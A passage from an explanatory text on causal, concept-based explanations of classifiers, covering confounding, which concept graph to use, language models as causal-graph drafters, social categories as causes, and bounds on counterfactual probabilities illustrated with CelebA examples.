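| ICA-LiNGAM algorithm | 98.79% | 98.66% | 93.88% | 93.83% |
| NO TEARS algorithm | 98.73% | 97.99% | 94.30% | 93.96% |
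| PC algorithm | 98.37% | 98.83% | 92.84% | 93.44% |
| No arrows between concepts | 98.58% | 98.44% | 93.76% | 93.44% |

The local variant's best fidelity is 98.79% without the penalty and 98.83% with it, although these come from different graphs. For any one graph, the penalty raises or lowers fidelity by less than one percentage point. A surrogate can imitate the black box well even when the exogenous values are dependent, so fidelity can't show whether they are independent. None of the metrics that Moreira and colleagues list measures how independent the values became.

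Even a perfect score from the discriminator would reveal little about the real causes. In the studio example, DiConStruct could make the exogenous values for makeup and nose independent by giving more weight to the arrow from makeup to nose. The penalty would then have made the studio's effect look like an effect of makeup.

### Which violations can data reveal?

Researchers can easily measure dependence between the vocabulary and other labelled attributes. With CelebA, for example, they could compare how often each unused label applies to young and old people. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* proposes using such correlations between attributes to measure confounding. If an unused label depends strongly on a concept, it probably belongs in the vocabulary. Researchers cannot make this comparison for unlabelled attributes, such as the type of lighting.

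If the generator compresses the residual factors into a code, a researcher can also train a predictor to recover the concepts from it. If the predictor can recover a person's age, the code isn't independent of age. But if it can't, the encoder may have removed everything related to age, including wrinkles and lighting, and the decoder may add them back whenever someone requests an older face.

Data can sometimes reveal a hidden common cause of two concepts. If a graph has no arrow between grey hair and glasses, people with the same values for all the causes in the graph should be equally likely to have grey hair whether or not they wear glasses. If they aren't, the graph is missing an arrow or the two concepts share a hidden cause. This test doesn't work for makeup and noses, because the graph has an arrow between them that can account for any correlation. An experiment could settle that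 case by assigning makeup at random and checking whether noses still look pointier with it.

### Omitted variables in text

For text, independence between an attribute and everything else is rarely plausible. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give the example of film scripts, where humour tends to come with optimism. A simple comparison of funny and serious scripts would mix the effects of the two. They define an isolated effect that gives the rest of the text the same distribution in both cases:

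isolated effect = E[Y(1, rest) − Y(0, rest)]

Here 1 and 0 mean that the attribute is present or absent, and Y is a reader's response, though it could also be a black-box model's output. The method estimates the effect from existing texts by giving more weight to unusual combinations of the attribute and the rest of the text, and it combines these weights with a model that predicts Y. For example, if only 1% of texts with a certain kind of "rest" are funny, each funny one gets a weight of 100.

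Both the weights and the predictions require a numerical summary of the rest of the text, which inevitably leaves something out. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the classic result for linear models, in which the bias depends on how strongly the omitted variable affects the outcome and how unevenly it is distributed between the groups. *Visual Polarization Measurement Using Counterfactual Image Generation* (2025) derives a similar bias for features extracted from images. Lin and colleagues adapt a more general theory from *Long Story Short* (2021) to obtain the bound

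|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

where σ is the typical error in predicting Y and ν is the typical size of the weights. Both can be estimated from data. C_Y and C_D describe how much the omitted information would have improved the predictions and changed the weights. The researcher has to choose these two values, since nobody can measure the influence of information that is missing.

A more detailed summary usually reduces σ but can increase ν. If the summary describes the rest of a script so fully that it almost perfectly predicts whether the script is funny, the few scripts that don't match the prediction will receive enormous weights.

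Lin and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews, using simulated helpfulness votes that depended on ten categories of words. They estimated the effect of one category at a time while including two to nine of the others in the summary. Including more categories brought the estimates closer to the true effects.

A test on Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs was less conclusive. The test compared estimates of the drugs' relative effect with a clinical trial's result, and every estimate's confidence interval contained both that result and zero. Shortening two of the most detailed summaries to 200 numbers moved the estimates based on them from outside the trial's confidence interval to inside it, so a more detailed summary does not always give a better estimate.

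### Allowing for a hidden common cause

Researchers who suspect a hidden common cause can include it in the causal model, but they will usually get a range instead of a single answer. *Causal computations in Semi Markovian Structural Causal Models using divide and conquer* (Bjøru, Cabañas and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate this range for three yes-or-no variables. The first affects the second, which affects the third, and a hidden variable affects both the second and third. For example, a random offer of a makeover might affect whether people wear makeup, which might affect how their nose looks, and the hidden variable might be the studio, which affects both makeup and nose.

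There are four possible rules for how makeup responds to the offer and four for how the nose responds to makeup. Each set of rules has its own probabilities unless a hidden common cause relates them, in which case the model needs a probability for each of the 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The data provide only seven independent equations for these 16 unknowns. For instance, if someone would wear makeup whatever the offer, we never observe what their nose would look like without it. The method finds the extreme solutions, computes the answer under each, and reports the lowest and highest.

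Bjøru, Cabañas and colleagues applied it to 500 randomly generated distributions and calculated the probability that the third variable would occur with the second but not without it. The range of possible answers was 0.470 wide on average, and narrowed to 0.361 when they added data from an experiment on the second variable.

Ignoring the hidden cause also made the range narrower, at 0.395, but falsely precise. It contained the whole correct range in only about 14% of cases and lay strictly inside it in 66%. Treating the second and third variables as one is safer, because the range then always contains the correct range. But we then can't ask how the second variable affects the third, which in the example is the question about makeup and noses.

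The exact calculation was feasible because the model was small. If two concepts each have two yes-or-no causes in the graph and share a hidden cause, there are already 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of rules.

The random offer of a makeover is an instrument, a variable that affects the outcome only through the treatment and has no connection to the hidden cause. *Nonparametric Identification and Inference for Counterfactual Distributions with Confounding* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) uses an instrument to learn a stand-in for the hidden cause. Sun and Zhang prove that this method can recover the distribution of outcomes under each treatment if the instrument has enough influence and different hidden causes produce different patterns in the data. Like Moreira and colleagues, they add an independence penalty during training, but theirs makes the learned variable independent of the instrument, which researchers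 can observe. CelebA has no obvious instrument for makeup.

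## Must the concept graph be true of the world?

Without an instrument or an experiment, whoever builds the explanation has to decide whether to draw an arrow from makeup to nose shape. For young women, the probability that adding makeup would change the same classifier's label to "attractive" was 0.410 with the arrows of Bjøru and colleagues and 0.353 without them. With the arrows, some of the generated women get a pointier nose or arched eyebrows along with the makeup, and a pointy nose is often enough to change the label by itself. Without them, the generator adds makeup without changing the nose. Both figures describe how the classifier responds to certain photographs, but they are based on different assumptions about which photographs would result from adding makeup.

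The arrows from age can matter more for one person than for a group. For the woman whom the classifier would have labelled old with probability 0.121, the probability falls to 0 if age has no effect on hair or glasses. Across all the faces labelled young, removing the arrows only lowers the probability from 0.972 to 0.966, because the wrinkles and other signs of age that StarGAN adds are nearly always enough to change the label.

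### Total and direct effects

Calculating with the graph's arrows gives the total effect of a change, while treating the concepts as independent gives only the direct effect. Bjøru and colleagues prefer the total effect because it doesn't depend on how many signs of age the graph includes, whereas the direct effect shrinks as the graph includes more of them.

Suppose a classifier labels a face old if it has wrinkles or grey hair. A young person has neither, but if they were old, they would have wrinkles with probability 0.6 and grey hair with probability 0.5, independently. The classifier would then label them old with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

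| Concepts in the graph | Total effect of age | Direct effect of age |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Age, grey hair | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Age, grey hair, wrinkles | 0.8 | 0 |

If grey hair is in the graph, the direct effect of age is measured with the person's hair unchanged, so only wrinkles can change the label. If wrinkles are in the graph too, nothing visible is left to change. "Age has no direct effect on this classifier" would then be correct but very misleading.

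Leaving signs of age out of the graph does not distort the total effect as long as the generator adds them. Reversing an arrow is much worse. If the arrow ran from grey hair to age, an intervention that turned someone's hair grey could also add wrinkles, and an intervention that made them older would not turn their hair grey.

### The reader's world and an invented one

Bjøru and colleagues want the graph to match the world at the reader's level of understanding, which they assume is imprecise but not false. Their reason is that a reader who is told "the classifier would have labelled you old if you had been old" will imagine what ageing does to people, including to their hair. If the explainer used a graph in which age doesn't affect hair, the reader will misunderstand the result even if the arithmetic is right. The graph doesn't need to include the biology of hair pigment, because the reader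 isn't thinking about that.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *LIBERTy*. They built a benchmark for explanation methods by inventing causal models and having GPT-4o write job applications, medical posts and interviews from them. They argue that these causal models need not match reality, because faithfulness concerns only the model being explained. A good explanation describes the effects of whatever that model relies on, whether true causes, simplifications or accidental correlations. They add that their graphs are not arbitrary. One comes from a study of violence against nurses in Minnesota, and statistical patterns in real data informed the other two.

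This argument works for a benchmark because the invented graph produced the texts. In the graph for job applications, gender affects the hiring label only through other concepts, such as education and work experience. When the researchers change an applicant's gender, the applicant's education may also change according to the graph, and GPT-4o writes the resulting application. These applicants don't exist outside the benchmark, so no other graph could be correct for them.

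A real applicant's education does not follow the invented graph. The effect of gender on a hiring model's output depends on both the model and what else about the applicant would differ if their gender were different, just as the effect of makeup depended on noses. An explanation can therefore be wrong about a concept's effect for real people even if it correctly describes how the model treats every possible application.

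### Causal Concept Graph Models

A predictor may also reason in an order that reverses real causes. Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, give the example of a model that infers smoking from lung cancer and a heart attack from smoking. Such a model might predict heart attacks well, although smoking causes lung cancer. They want a graph of the predictor's own reasoning, whether or not it matches biology. They build a new predictor that has to reason along a visible graph, so their method replaces the black box instead of explaining it.

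The predictor treats concepts and labels as a single list of k variables. A neural network reads the input and produces a separate code u_i for each variable. The predictor makes a first guess v′_i from this code alone, then makes a final prediction v_i from the same code and the first guesses for other variables. A k × k matrix A of learned weights determines which guesses each prediction can use, and the nonzero weights are the arrows of the graph.

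Training sets weak weights to zero and discourages loops by adding the penalty

Tr[(I + (β/k) A∘A)^k] − k

Here A∘A contains the square of each weight, I is the identity matrix, β is a positive constant, and Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. The diagonal of a matrix power sums over all the paths that return to their starting point, so the penalty is zero when the graph has no loops. Training for the final predictions also uses the true labels in place of the first guesses, which prepares the predictor for people who later override one of its values.

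In a graph without loops, the final predictions can be chained together. Each variable further down is computed from the final predictions of its causes, and a user can trace any output back through the chain. To find what the predictor would output if a concept were different, the user intervenes on that concept and recomputes everything downstream.

On four datasets, this predictor's accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. On CelebA it was 78.2%, compared with 79.6%. The graph also made corrections more useful. After people corrected seven concepts on CelebA, accuracy on the remaining variables rose by about 15 percentage points. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, correcting one concept does not improve predictions of the others.

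Dominici and colleagues also tested whether users could stop one variable from influencing another, for instance to remove a bias. They fixed every variable that the first one pointed to in the graph, then changed the first one. In their model, this change had no effect on the other variable, whereas about 98% of the effect remained in a concept bottleneck model on CelebA. Their model's design guarantees this result, because fixing those variables blocks every path from the first variable to the other.

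However, a concept can influence the prediction in ways the graph doesn't show. All the codes come from the same photograph, so the code for lipstick may also contain information about the person's smile. Setting "smiling" to "no" inside the predictor would not remove that information or show what the predictor would output for a photograph in which the same person wasn't smiling.

The graph learned from CelebA should not be read as a graph of the world. The predictor infers lipstick from "attractive" and, less directly, from smiling or high cheekbones, but smiling doesn't cause people to wear lipstick. In another version, Dominici and colleagues fixed the arrows in advance, using a graph that a causal discovery algorithm had found in the labels. That version was 78.4% accurate on CelebA, about as accurate as the one with the learned graph.

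### Do the three positions conflict?

Suppose a hospital's predictor reads chest scans, infers smoking only from signs of lung cancer, and infers heart attack risk only from smoking. One patient smokes and has lung cancer, and the predictor predicts a high risk. Suppose also that in reality smoking raises the risk of a heart attack but lung cancer doesn't. The table gives three questions about this patient.

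| Question | What we need to answer it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the patient's real risk have been lower without cancer? | The world's graph | No, because the patient would still smoke |
| What does the predictor output if someone switches "lung cancer" off inside it? | The predictor's graph | Low risk |
| What would the predictor have output if the patient had not had cancer? | The world's graph to work out the scan, then the predictor itself | Low risk |

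Bjøru and colleagues ask the third kind of question. They don't need the predictor's graph, because they run the predictor on the changed input and its output reflects any backwards reasoning. Here the explanation would reveal a mistake, since the predicted risk falls but the real risk doesn't.

The last two questions have the same answer in this case, but their answers can differ. If the patient had never smoked, they would probably not have had cancer, and the predictor would not have detected any. Yet switching "smoking" off inside the predictor doesn't change its prediction of cancer, because cancer comes before smoking in its graph.

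The three positions therefore conflict only if someone uses one kind of graph for another's purpose, such as using the predictor's graph to advise patients. Dominici and colleagues recommend their graphs for verifying and controlling a model, not for understanding how the data arose.

They object to surrogates such as DiConStruct because a surrogate can match a black box's outputs without computing them in a similar way. DiConStruct's results on bird photographs support this, since its fidelity hardly depended on the graph. When DiConStruct learns the graph's arrows from data about the concepts, the arrows describe the world at best, and only the weights that connect the concepts to the score describe the black box.

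### Why do several graphs fit the same data?

The simplest case has two variables. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, point out that data cannot distinguish X → Y from Y → X without further assumptions, because

P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

Both sides equal the probability of seeing the two values together. So a model in which makeup affects how noses look can fit CelebA as well as one in which noses affect who wears makeup.

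A third variable sometimes helps. If age affects both grey hair and glasses, and nothing else connects them, then hair and glasses are unrelated among people of the same age. The same pattern would appear if grey hair caused age and age caused glasses, but generally not if grey hair and glasses both caused age. Data can therefore rule out this last graph but can't show which of the other two is correct.

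Causal discovery algorithms use such patterns and add assumptions. The PC algorithm tests which variables are independent given others, while NO TEARS searches for the loop-free graph that scores best on the data. ICA-LiNGAM can find the direction of an arrow by assuming that effects are linear and errors are not normally distributed. Yes-or-no labels like CelebA's do not fit that assumption.

People can supply what the data lack, but they often disagree. Srivastava and colleagues describe a graph of Alzheimer's disease that drew on five specialists, whose own graphs differed substantially. The final version kept the arrows that at least two of them had drawn.

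Bjøru and colleagues had to settle similar questions for CelebA. Their graph has an arrow from gender to smiling, which are correlated in the photographs. They concede that the arrow is disputable. They kept it because it could fairly summarize a longer causal chain, in which society expects men and women to smile differently and people's habits follow. But if the correlation comes from how the photographs were selected, the graph should not include the arrow.

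They used the second argument when they forced age and gender to be independent. An arrow from gender to age would have meant that changing a young woman's gender could also make her old. That is absurd enough to rule out the arrow, but the case of smiling is less clear.

The choice also affects the results. Among unsmiling young people whom the attractiveness classifier had labelled "not attractive", adding a smile changed the label for 24% of the women and 18% of the men. Such changes can count towards the effect of gender only if the graph includes the arrow.

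### Can a language model draw the graph?

Bjøru and colleagues had a language model set the direction of their arrows, and they suggest that language models make expert knowledge easier to get. Early tests were encouraging, but many used well-known graphs that the models may have memorised. When Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 the name and variables of one of these, a small graph of lung disease called Asia, it reproduced every arrow. For newer graphs, including the one of Alzheimer's disease, the same test gave a score of zero.

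They then compared methods by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a method finds most of the true arrows and adds few false ones. A method based on a language model scored 0.93 on Asia but 0.54 on the Alzheimer's graph. Starting the PC algorithm from the language model's graph raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

Memorisation does not explain everything. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano could reproduce the Asia graph almost perfectly but showed little or no memory of four other graphs. *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model with statistics, found no evidence that its results came from memorised graphs. Removing familiar terms from the variables' names and descriptions noticeably lowered its scores in only one group of datasets.

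The most detailed evidence on individual arrows comes from Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*. For every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs, they asked 12 language models whether the first directly causes the second. The models drew far too many arrows. The table shows how often they drew an arrow where the published graph had none.

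| Actual relation | Share the models labelled a direct cause |
|---|---|
| Indirect cause | 40.0% |
| Cause in the opposite direction | 36.0% |
| Any other pair without an arrow | 28.2% |

The models were also overconfident, assigning a confidence of at least 80% to more than four fifths of their errors on indirect and reversed causes. Larger models did better on most of the graphs, but on the largest graph, with 186 variables, average F1 was 0.03 for both small and large models.

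All 12 models were open-weight and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do considerably better. The published graphs may also contain mistakes, given how much experts disagree.

Some of these errors matter more than others in a concept graph. If age affects eyesight and eyesight affects glasses, adding a direct arrow from age to glasses does little harm, because with enough data the fitted model will give that arrow almost no influence. A reversed arrow does more harm because it changes which concepts respond to an intervention. Bjøru and colleagues asked a language model only about direction, which avoids many unnecessary arrows but still relies on the model to avoid reversals.

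A better language model would not necessarily get the arrow from gender to smiling right either, because that arrow depends on how the photographs got into CelebA, and the concept names contain no information about that.

### When one concept is part of another

The arrows from gender face a more basic objection. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many supposed effects of a social category are part of what the category is. Their first example is religion. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what being Catholic is, just as hydrogen is part of water, so neither causes the other in the way that a thrown rock causes a window to break.

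This matters because an SCM has to be modular, meaning we can change one mechanism without changing the others. In a graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "Sunday Mass", we could send all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, and the model would imply that being Catholic still had all its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the category itself would have changed. They accept that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, because their claim is about what the category means in society.

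Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex, using a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but this gap disappeared within departments. It arose overall because more women applied to competitive departments. A causal analysis separates the direct effect of sex on admission from the effect that passes through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. If men and women applied to mathematics equally often, sex would mean something different, so a result about that world may not show whether admissions are discriminatory in ours.

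If they are right, the objection is a bigger problem for the direct effect of gender in CelebA than for the total effect. Suppose a generator turns a woman into a man and removes her makeup. It produces the same photograph whether makeup is an effect of gender or part of it, so the total effect is the same. The direct effect holds makeup fixed and attributes only the rest of the change to gender, which makes little sense if makeup is part of gender. The objection applies less to age, because a person's date of birth comes before their wrinkles and can be defined without them.

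*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) reviews several replies, mostly about race. Greiner and Rubin suggest studying the effect of perceived race instead of race itself, and Weinberger suggests studying signals of race, such as the name on a job application. These replies seem well suited to image classifiers, which have access only to a person's appearance. But Mossé and colleagues doubt that they solve the problem. Perceptions of race are bound up with perceptions of names and education, and treating all of these as mere signals reduces race to looks and ancestry, the view that the objection rejects.

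Their own solution uses two causal models at different levels. They illustrate this with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. One model can describe the exact shade, such as crimson or scarlet, and another only the colour. Changing an object from red to blue necessarily changes its shade, but this isn't a problem if colour and shade are in separate models. Similarly, one model can contain race and another the names, schools and other things that make up race, with a rule called an alignment connecting the two.

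The alignment works perfectly only if every way of making the same change has the same effect. The bird ignores both cyan and turquoise, so changing the object to blue has one clear result. Changing the name on an application from Greg to Jamal may have a different effect from changing the university from Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. If so, someone has to decide how to combine the two effects into a single effect of race.

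Someone also has to decide what to hold fixed. Mossé and colleagues imagine a test for gender discrimination in which a man and a woman attend the same job interviews, both wearing makeup and a skirt. One could say that only gender differs between them, or that makeup and clothing are part of gender and should have differed too. Mossé and colleagues think the choice between these views is partly a moral question, which no causal model can settle.

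With a classifier, a researcher can at least test whether it matters which counterfactual is chosen. The researcher can generate several male versions of the woman in a photograph, with and without makeup or a smile, and run the classifier on each. If the label is the same every time, there is no need to decide which version is the right comparison. If it changes, the answer to "What if she had been a man?" depends on that choice.

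## Why do the graph and the data not fix the answer?

Even people who agree on the graph, and on what changing a concept involves, can get different answers from the same data. Suppose researchers assign half of a large group of school-leavers at random to a training scheme. A year later, half of those on the scheme have a job, and so do half of the others. The scheme may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have got a job for everyone who would otherwise have been out of work and prevented everyone else from having one. The experiment measures how often each outcome occurs with and without the scheme, but it can't show both outcomes for one person, because each person either went on the scheme or didn't.

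Both stories correspond to simple structural functions. In the first, the exogenous variable alone determines who gets a job, and in the second, the scheme reverses the outcome the exogenous variable would have produced. The two SCMs give the same probabilities for every experiment. But for someone who skipped the scheme and is out of work, the probability that the scheme would have got them a job is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

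*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives the general result, known as the causal hierarchy theorem. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) explains that, except for some SCMs, one can find two models that give the same results for all interventions but different counterfactuals. An experiment gives the distribution of outcomes under each condition separately, whereas a counterfactual depends on how the outcomes under two conditions are related in the same case. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) bases its account of Pearl's three levels on this distinction.

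A quantity is identifiable if every causal model that fits the available data and the assumed graph gives it the same value. In *Computational Identifiability*, Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026) used simulation to look for the limits of identifiability. They generated many SCMs in which an unobserved trait changed how strongly each individual responded to a treatment, and trained neural networks to estimate the effects from 100 observations at a time. The networks could use ordinary data to learn the average effect for people with the same observed characteristics. To learn individual effects, they needed pairs showing the same individual with and without the treatment, which are usually available only in simulation. Pairs of different individuals with the same observed characteristics did not help.

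For questions about a classifier, the difficulty comes from the concepts that respond to the change. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) proves a version of this for people who want advice on how to change a decision. If anything else depends on what they change, it is in general impossible to guarantee that the advice will work without knowing the true structural functions, no matter how much data there is or what type.

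### Two models of grey hair

In the age model of Bjøru and colleagues, a full SCM needs a probability for each of the 16 possible rules for grey hair. CelebA gives the share of people with grey hair in each of the four groups. Together with the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, these shares give only five equations for 16 unknowns. With three causes there would be 256 rules and nine equations, and with four causes 65,536 rules and 17 equations. More photographs would only make the shares more precise. Even if an experiment could set people's ages, it would give the same four shares, because the graph has no hidden common causes.

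The table compares the published probabilities with another set that fits equally well.

| Rule | Published model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Never grey | 0.774 | 0.770 |
| Grey if male and young | 0 | 0.003 |
| Grey if male and old | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| Grey if young | 0 | 0.001 |
| Grey if old | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| Grey if male or old | 0.003 | 0 |
| Always grey | 0.001 | 0 |

To check the fit, add up the rules under which each group has grey hair.

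| Group | Published model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Young men | 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.004 | 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.004 |
| Old women | 0.071 + 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Old men | 0.151 + 0.071 + 0.003 + 0.001 = 0.226 | 0.151 + 0.075 = 0.226 |

The two models give nearly the same probability that a young man without grey hair would have grey hair if he were old, about 0.223 in the published model and 0.226/0.996 ≈ 0.227 in the second.

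The two models give opposite answers for a young man who is already grey. In the published model, the probability that he would be grey in old age is 1. In the second, only "male and young" and "young" fit him, and he would not be grey in old age under either, so the probability is 0. Averaging the two sets of weights gives a third model that also fits the data, and in that model the probability is 0.5.

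Now suppose the classifier labels his older face as old if the hair is grey and as young if it isn't. According to one explanation, the classifier would certainly have labelled him old if he had been old, and according to the other, it certainly would not have. Bjøru and colleagues warn that two causal models consistent with the same data can produce opposite explanations like these, both with certainty.

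The second model may be plausible even though people rarely stop being grey as they age, because CelebA's labels describe how hair looks in a photograph. A young actor who dyed his hair silver for a role would get the same label as a man who went grey early. Only four in a thousand young men in the model have grey hair, so a few men with dyed hair could make up much of the group.

### How far apart can the answers be?

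Let e be the probability of the outcome we observed, among people with the same causes as this case. Let t be the probability of the outcome we are asking about, once the concept has its new value. If there are no hidden common causes, we can estimate e and t from the data, but not q, the share of people who would have the observed outcome under the old value and the outcome we are asking about under the new one.

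This share cannot be larger than e or t. If e and t add up to more than 1, the two groups must also overlap by at least e + t − 1. The counterfactual probability is q/e, so

max(0, (e + t − 1)/e) ≤ P(new outcome | observed outcome) ≤ min(1, t/e)

| Observed | Question | e | t | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young man, not grey | Grey if old? | 0.996 | 0.226 | 0.223 to 0.227 |
| Young man, grey | Grey if old? | 0.004 | 0.226 | 0 to 1 |
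| Young woman, not grey | Grey if old? | 0.999 | 0.075 | 0.074 to 0.075 |
| Old man, grey | Grey if young? | 0.226 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.018 |

The width of the range is the smallest of e, 1 − e, t and 1 − t, divided by e. When an observation is typical, 1 − e is small, so the range is narrow. When e is smaller than both t and 1 − t, the range runs from 0 to 1, because a model can move all of such a small group from one rule to another and still match the shares. The old man's range is narrow even though most old men aren't grey, because grey hair is very rare among the young.

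Explanations are therefore least certain for unusual cases. Bjøru and colleagues point out that these cases can be the ones that most need explaining, for instance when someone wants to check how a classifier behaves on inputs that were rare in its training data.

Tian and Pearl derive the same limits for the probability of sufficiency and show that nobody can tighten them without further assumptions. They also cover hidden common causes, if researchers have both an experiment and ordinary observations. For a change from x′ to x that might turn y′ into y, the limits are

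max(0, [P(y | do(x)) − P(y)] / P(x′, y′)) ≤ sufficiency ≤ min(1, [P(y | do(x)) − P(x, y)] / P(x′, y′))

In the earlier example, studio lighting made noses look pointy in photographs, and studio clients tended to wear makeup. Makeup had no effect on noses, but its probability of sufficiency was 0.37 or more under a model without the hidden cause. Suppose an experiment now assigns makeup at random, and 30% of noses look pointy with it. In the original photographs, 30% of people have a pointy-looking nose, 23% have both a pointy-looking nose and makeup, and 43% have neither. Together, these data limit the probability of sufficiency to between 0 and (0.30 − 0.23)/0.43 ≈ 0.16. This rules out 0.37 but does not establish the true value of 0. Either source of data alone would have left the range at 0 to 1.

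Data can answer some questions on Pearl's third level. One is how a treatment would have affected the people who didn't get it, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses as an example of a counterfactual. Here, (0.30 − 0.23)/0.50 = 14% of the people without makeup would have a pointy-looking nose with it. The same share already have one without makeup, but the data don't show whether these are the same people. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) works out which counterfactual probabilities experiments can reveal. Without added assumptions, experiments can't reveal the probability that an outcome would occur with a treatment but not without it. For something reversible like makeup, photographing the same person with and without it comes close to observing both outcomes, provided nothing else changes between the photographs, but this doesn't work for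 age.

### The published intervals

Bjøru and colleagues calculate ranges with a partially specified SCM, which has a graph and a set of permitted rules but does not specify their probabilities. The most general form, called canonical, includes every possible rule, so its range covers the answers from all models that fit the graph and the data.

| Question | Published model | All fitting models |
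|---|---|---|
| Would the classifier have labelled this young woman old if she were old? | 0.121 | 0.121 to 0.138 |
| The same question for everyone young whom it labelled young | 0.972 | 0.970 to 0.973 |
| Would makeup have changed "not attractive" to "attractive" for young women without it? | 0.410 | 0.401 to 0.442 |

In the first row, nearly all the uncertainty comes from glasses, since the woman's probability of grey hair is between 0.074 and 0.075. The published figures imply that about 7% of women like her would wear glasses in old age and just under 2% do when young. The answer is 0.121 if all the young wearers would still wear glasses in old age, because fewer of the 7% can then be women who don't wear them now, and 0.138 if none of them would. The published model gives the lowest possible value, apparently because under its rules nobody stops wearing glasses as they age.

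The second interval is narrow because the other signs of age that StarGAN adds are nearly always enough to change the label, so the rules for hair and glasses hardly matter. The makeup interval is wider, presumably because pointy noses and arched eyebrows are much more common among young women than grey hair is. A face without them is therefore less typical, so the fitting models can differ more.

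Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the midpoint of a narrow interval may be a reasonable approximation. But the three questions in the table favour narrow intervals. One concerns a young woman who, like most young women, has neither grey hair nor glasses, and the other two concern averages, to which rare cases contribute little. The results don't show how wide the interval would be for a young man with grey hair.

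The intervals also assume that the graph is known. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) looks for actions that work under several candidate graphs, fitting structural functions to each. It shows that sometimes no action works under all of them, even when one would work under a particular graph.

The interval of possible answers is hard to compute for larger models. *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* (2020) shows how to rewrite a partially specified SCM as a network that stores a set of probability distributions for each exogenous variable instead of one. *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) proves that exact calculation is NP-hard even when the graph has at most one path between any two variables, so no known method is fast in every case. It instead estimates the interval by fitting the model repeatedly from different starting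 points and recording the answer each time. These answers all lie inside the true interval, so too few runs will make the interval look too narrow and the data more informative than they are.

### What can narrow the range?

Assuming monotonicity reduces many of these ranges to a single number. In this example, it means that nobody would be grey when young but not when old, so the probability that a young man with grey hair would still have it if he were old is 1. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) divides the information that could narrow a range into trials that researchers can run and assumptions. It counts the probability that a treatment would reverse a good outcome among the assumptions, because no trial can measure it, and notes that setting this probability to zero is the same as assuming monotonicity.

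Data can refute monotonicity but not confirm it. If young men were grey more often than old men, the assumption would be false. The actual shares, 0.4% and 22.6%, pass this test. But the second grey-hair model produces the same shares, and in that model no young man with grey hair would still have it in old age. Tian and Pearl give a similar test for data with hidden common causes and show that any data that pass could have come from a monotonic model, but the same data could also have come from a non-monotonic one.

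A researcher can exclude rules that seem unrealistic. Of the 16 rules for grey hair, nine never make someone grey when young and not grey when old. Keeping only those nine settles any question that changes only a person's age. If being male also never prevents grey hair, six rules remain, and the graph and the data still do not fix their probabilities. The published model has five because it also leaves out "grey if male", which ignores age. In that model, a grey-haired young man has probability 1 of being grey if he were an old woman. With the missing rule restored, that probability could be anything from 0.25 to 1.

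Information about the case can narrow the range of possible probabilities without any assumption about the rules. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits from measurements of other characteristics. Suppose a bank approves half of its applicants, whether or not they have a guarantor. For someone it refused without a guarantor, the probability that having one would have changed the decision could be anything from 0 to 1. Now suppose half the applicants are new customers. The bank approves 90% of them with a guarantor and 10% without, and the figures for existing customers are the reverse. If guarantors are equally common in both groups, the range for a new customer refused without a guarantor is 0.89 to 1. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly narrows ranges by using whatever parts of the causal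 graph researchers know.

For concepts measured in numbers, researchers often assume additive noise:

concept = f(causes) + u

If a variable equals f(causes) + u and f is known, subtracting f(causes) from the observed value gives u exactly, and the counterfactual is a single number. In the loan example from Beckers, savings are three tenths of income plus an initial deposit, which is u. Someone with an income of 50,000 and savings of 34,000 must have started with 19,000. The bank refuses them because their income plus five times their savings is 220,000, below the threshold of 225,000. With an income of 60,000 and the same deposit, they would have savings of 37,000 and a total of 245,000, so the bank would approve the loan.

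Suppose, though, that nobody recorded the deposits. The data show only that, at every income, half of people have savings equal to three tenths of their income plus 19,000, and the other half have three tenths plus 11,000. The data would be the same if raising people's income from 50,000 to 60,000 moved those in the higher half to the lower half, and vice versa. This applicant would then have savings of 29,000 at the higher income, for a total of 205,000, and the bank would refuse again. We can rule this out from what we know about deposits, but not from the data.

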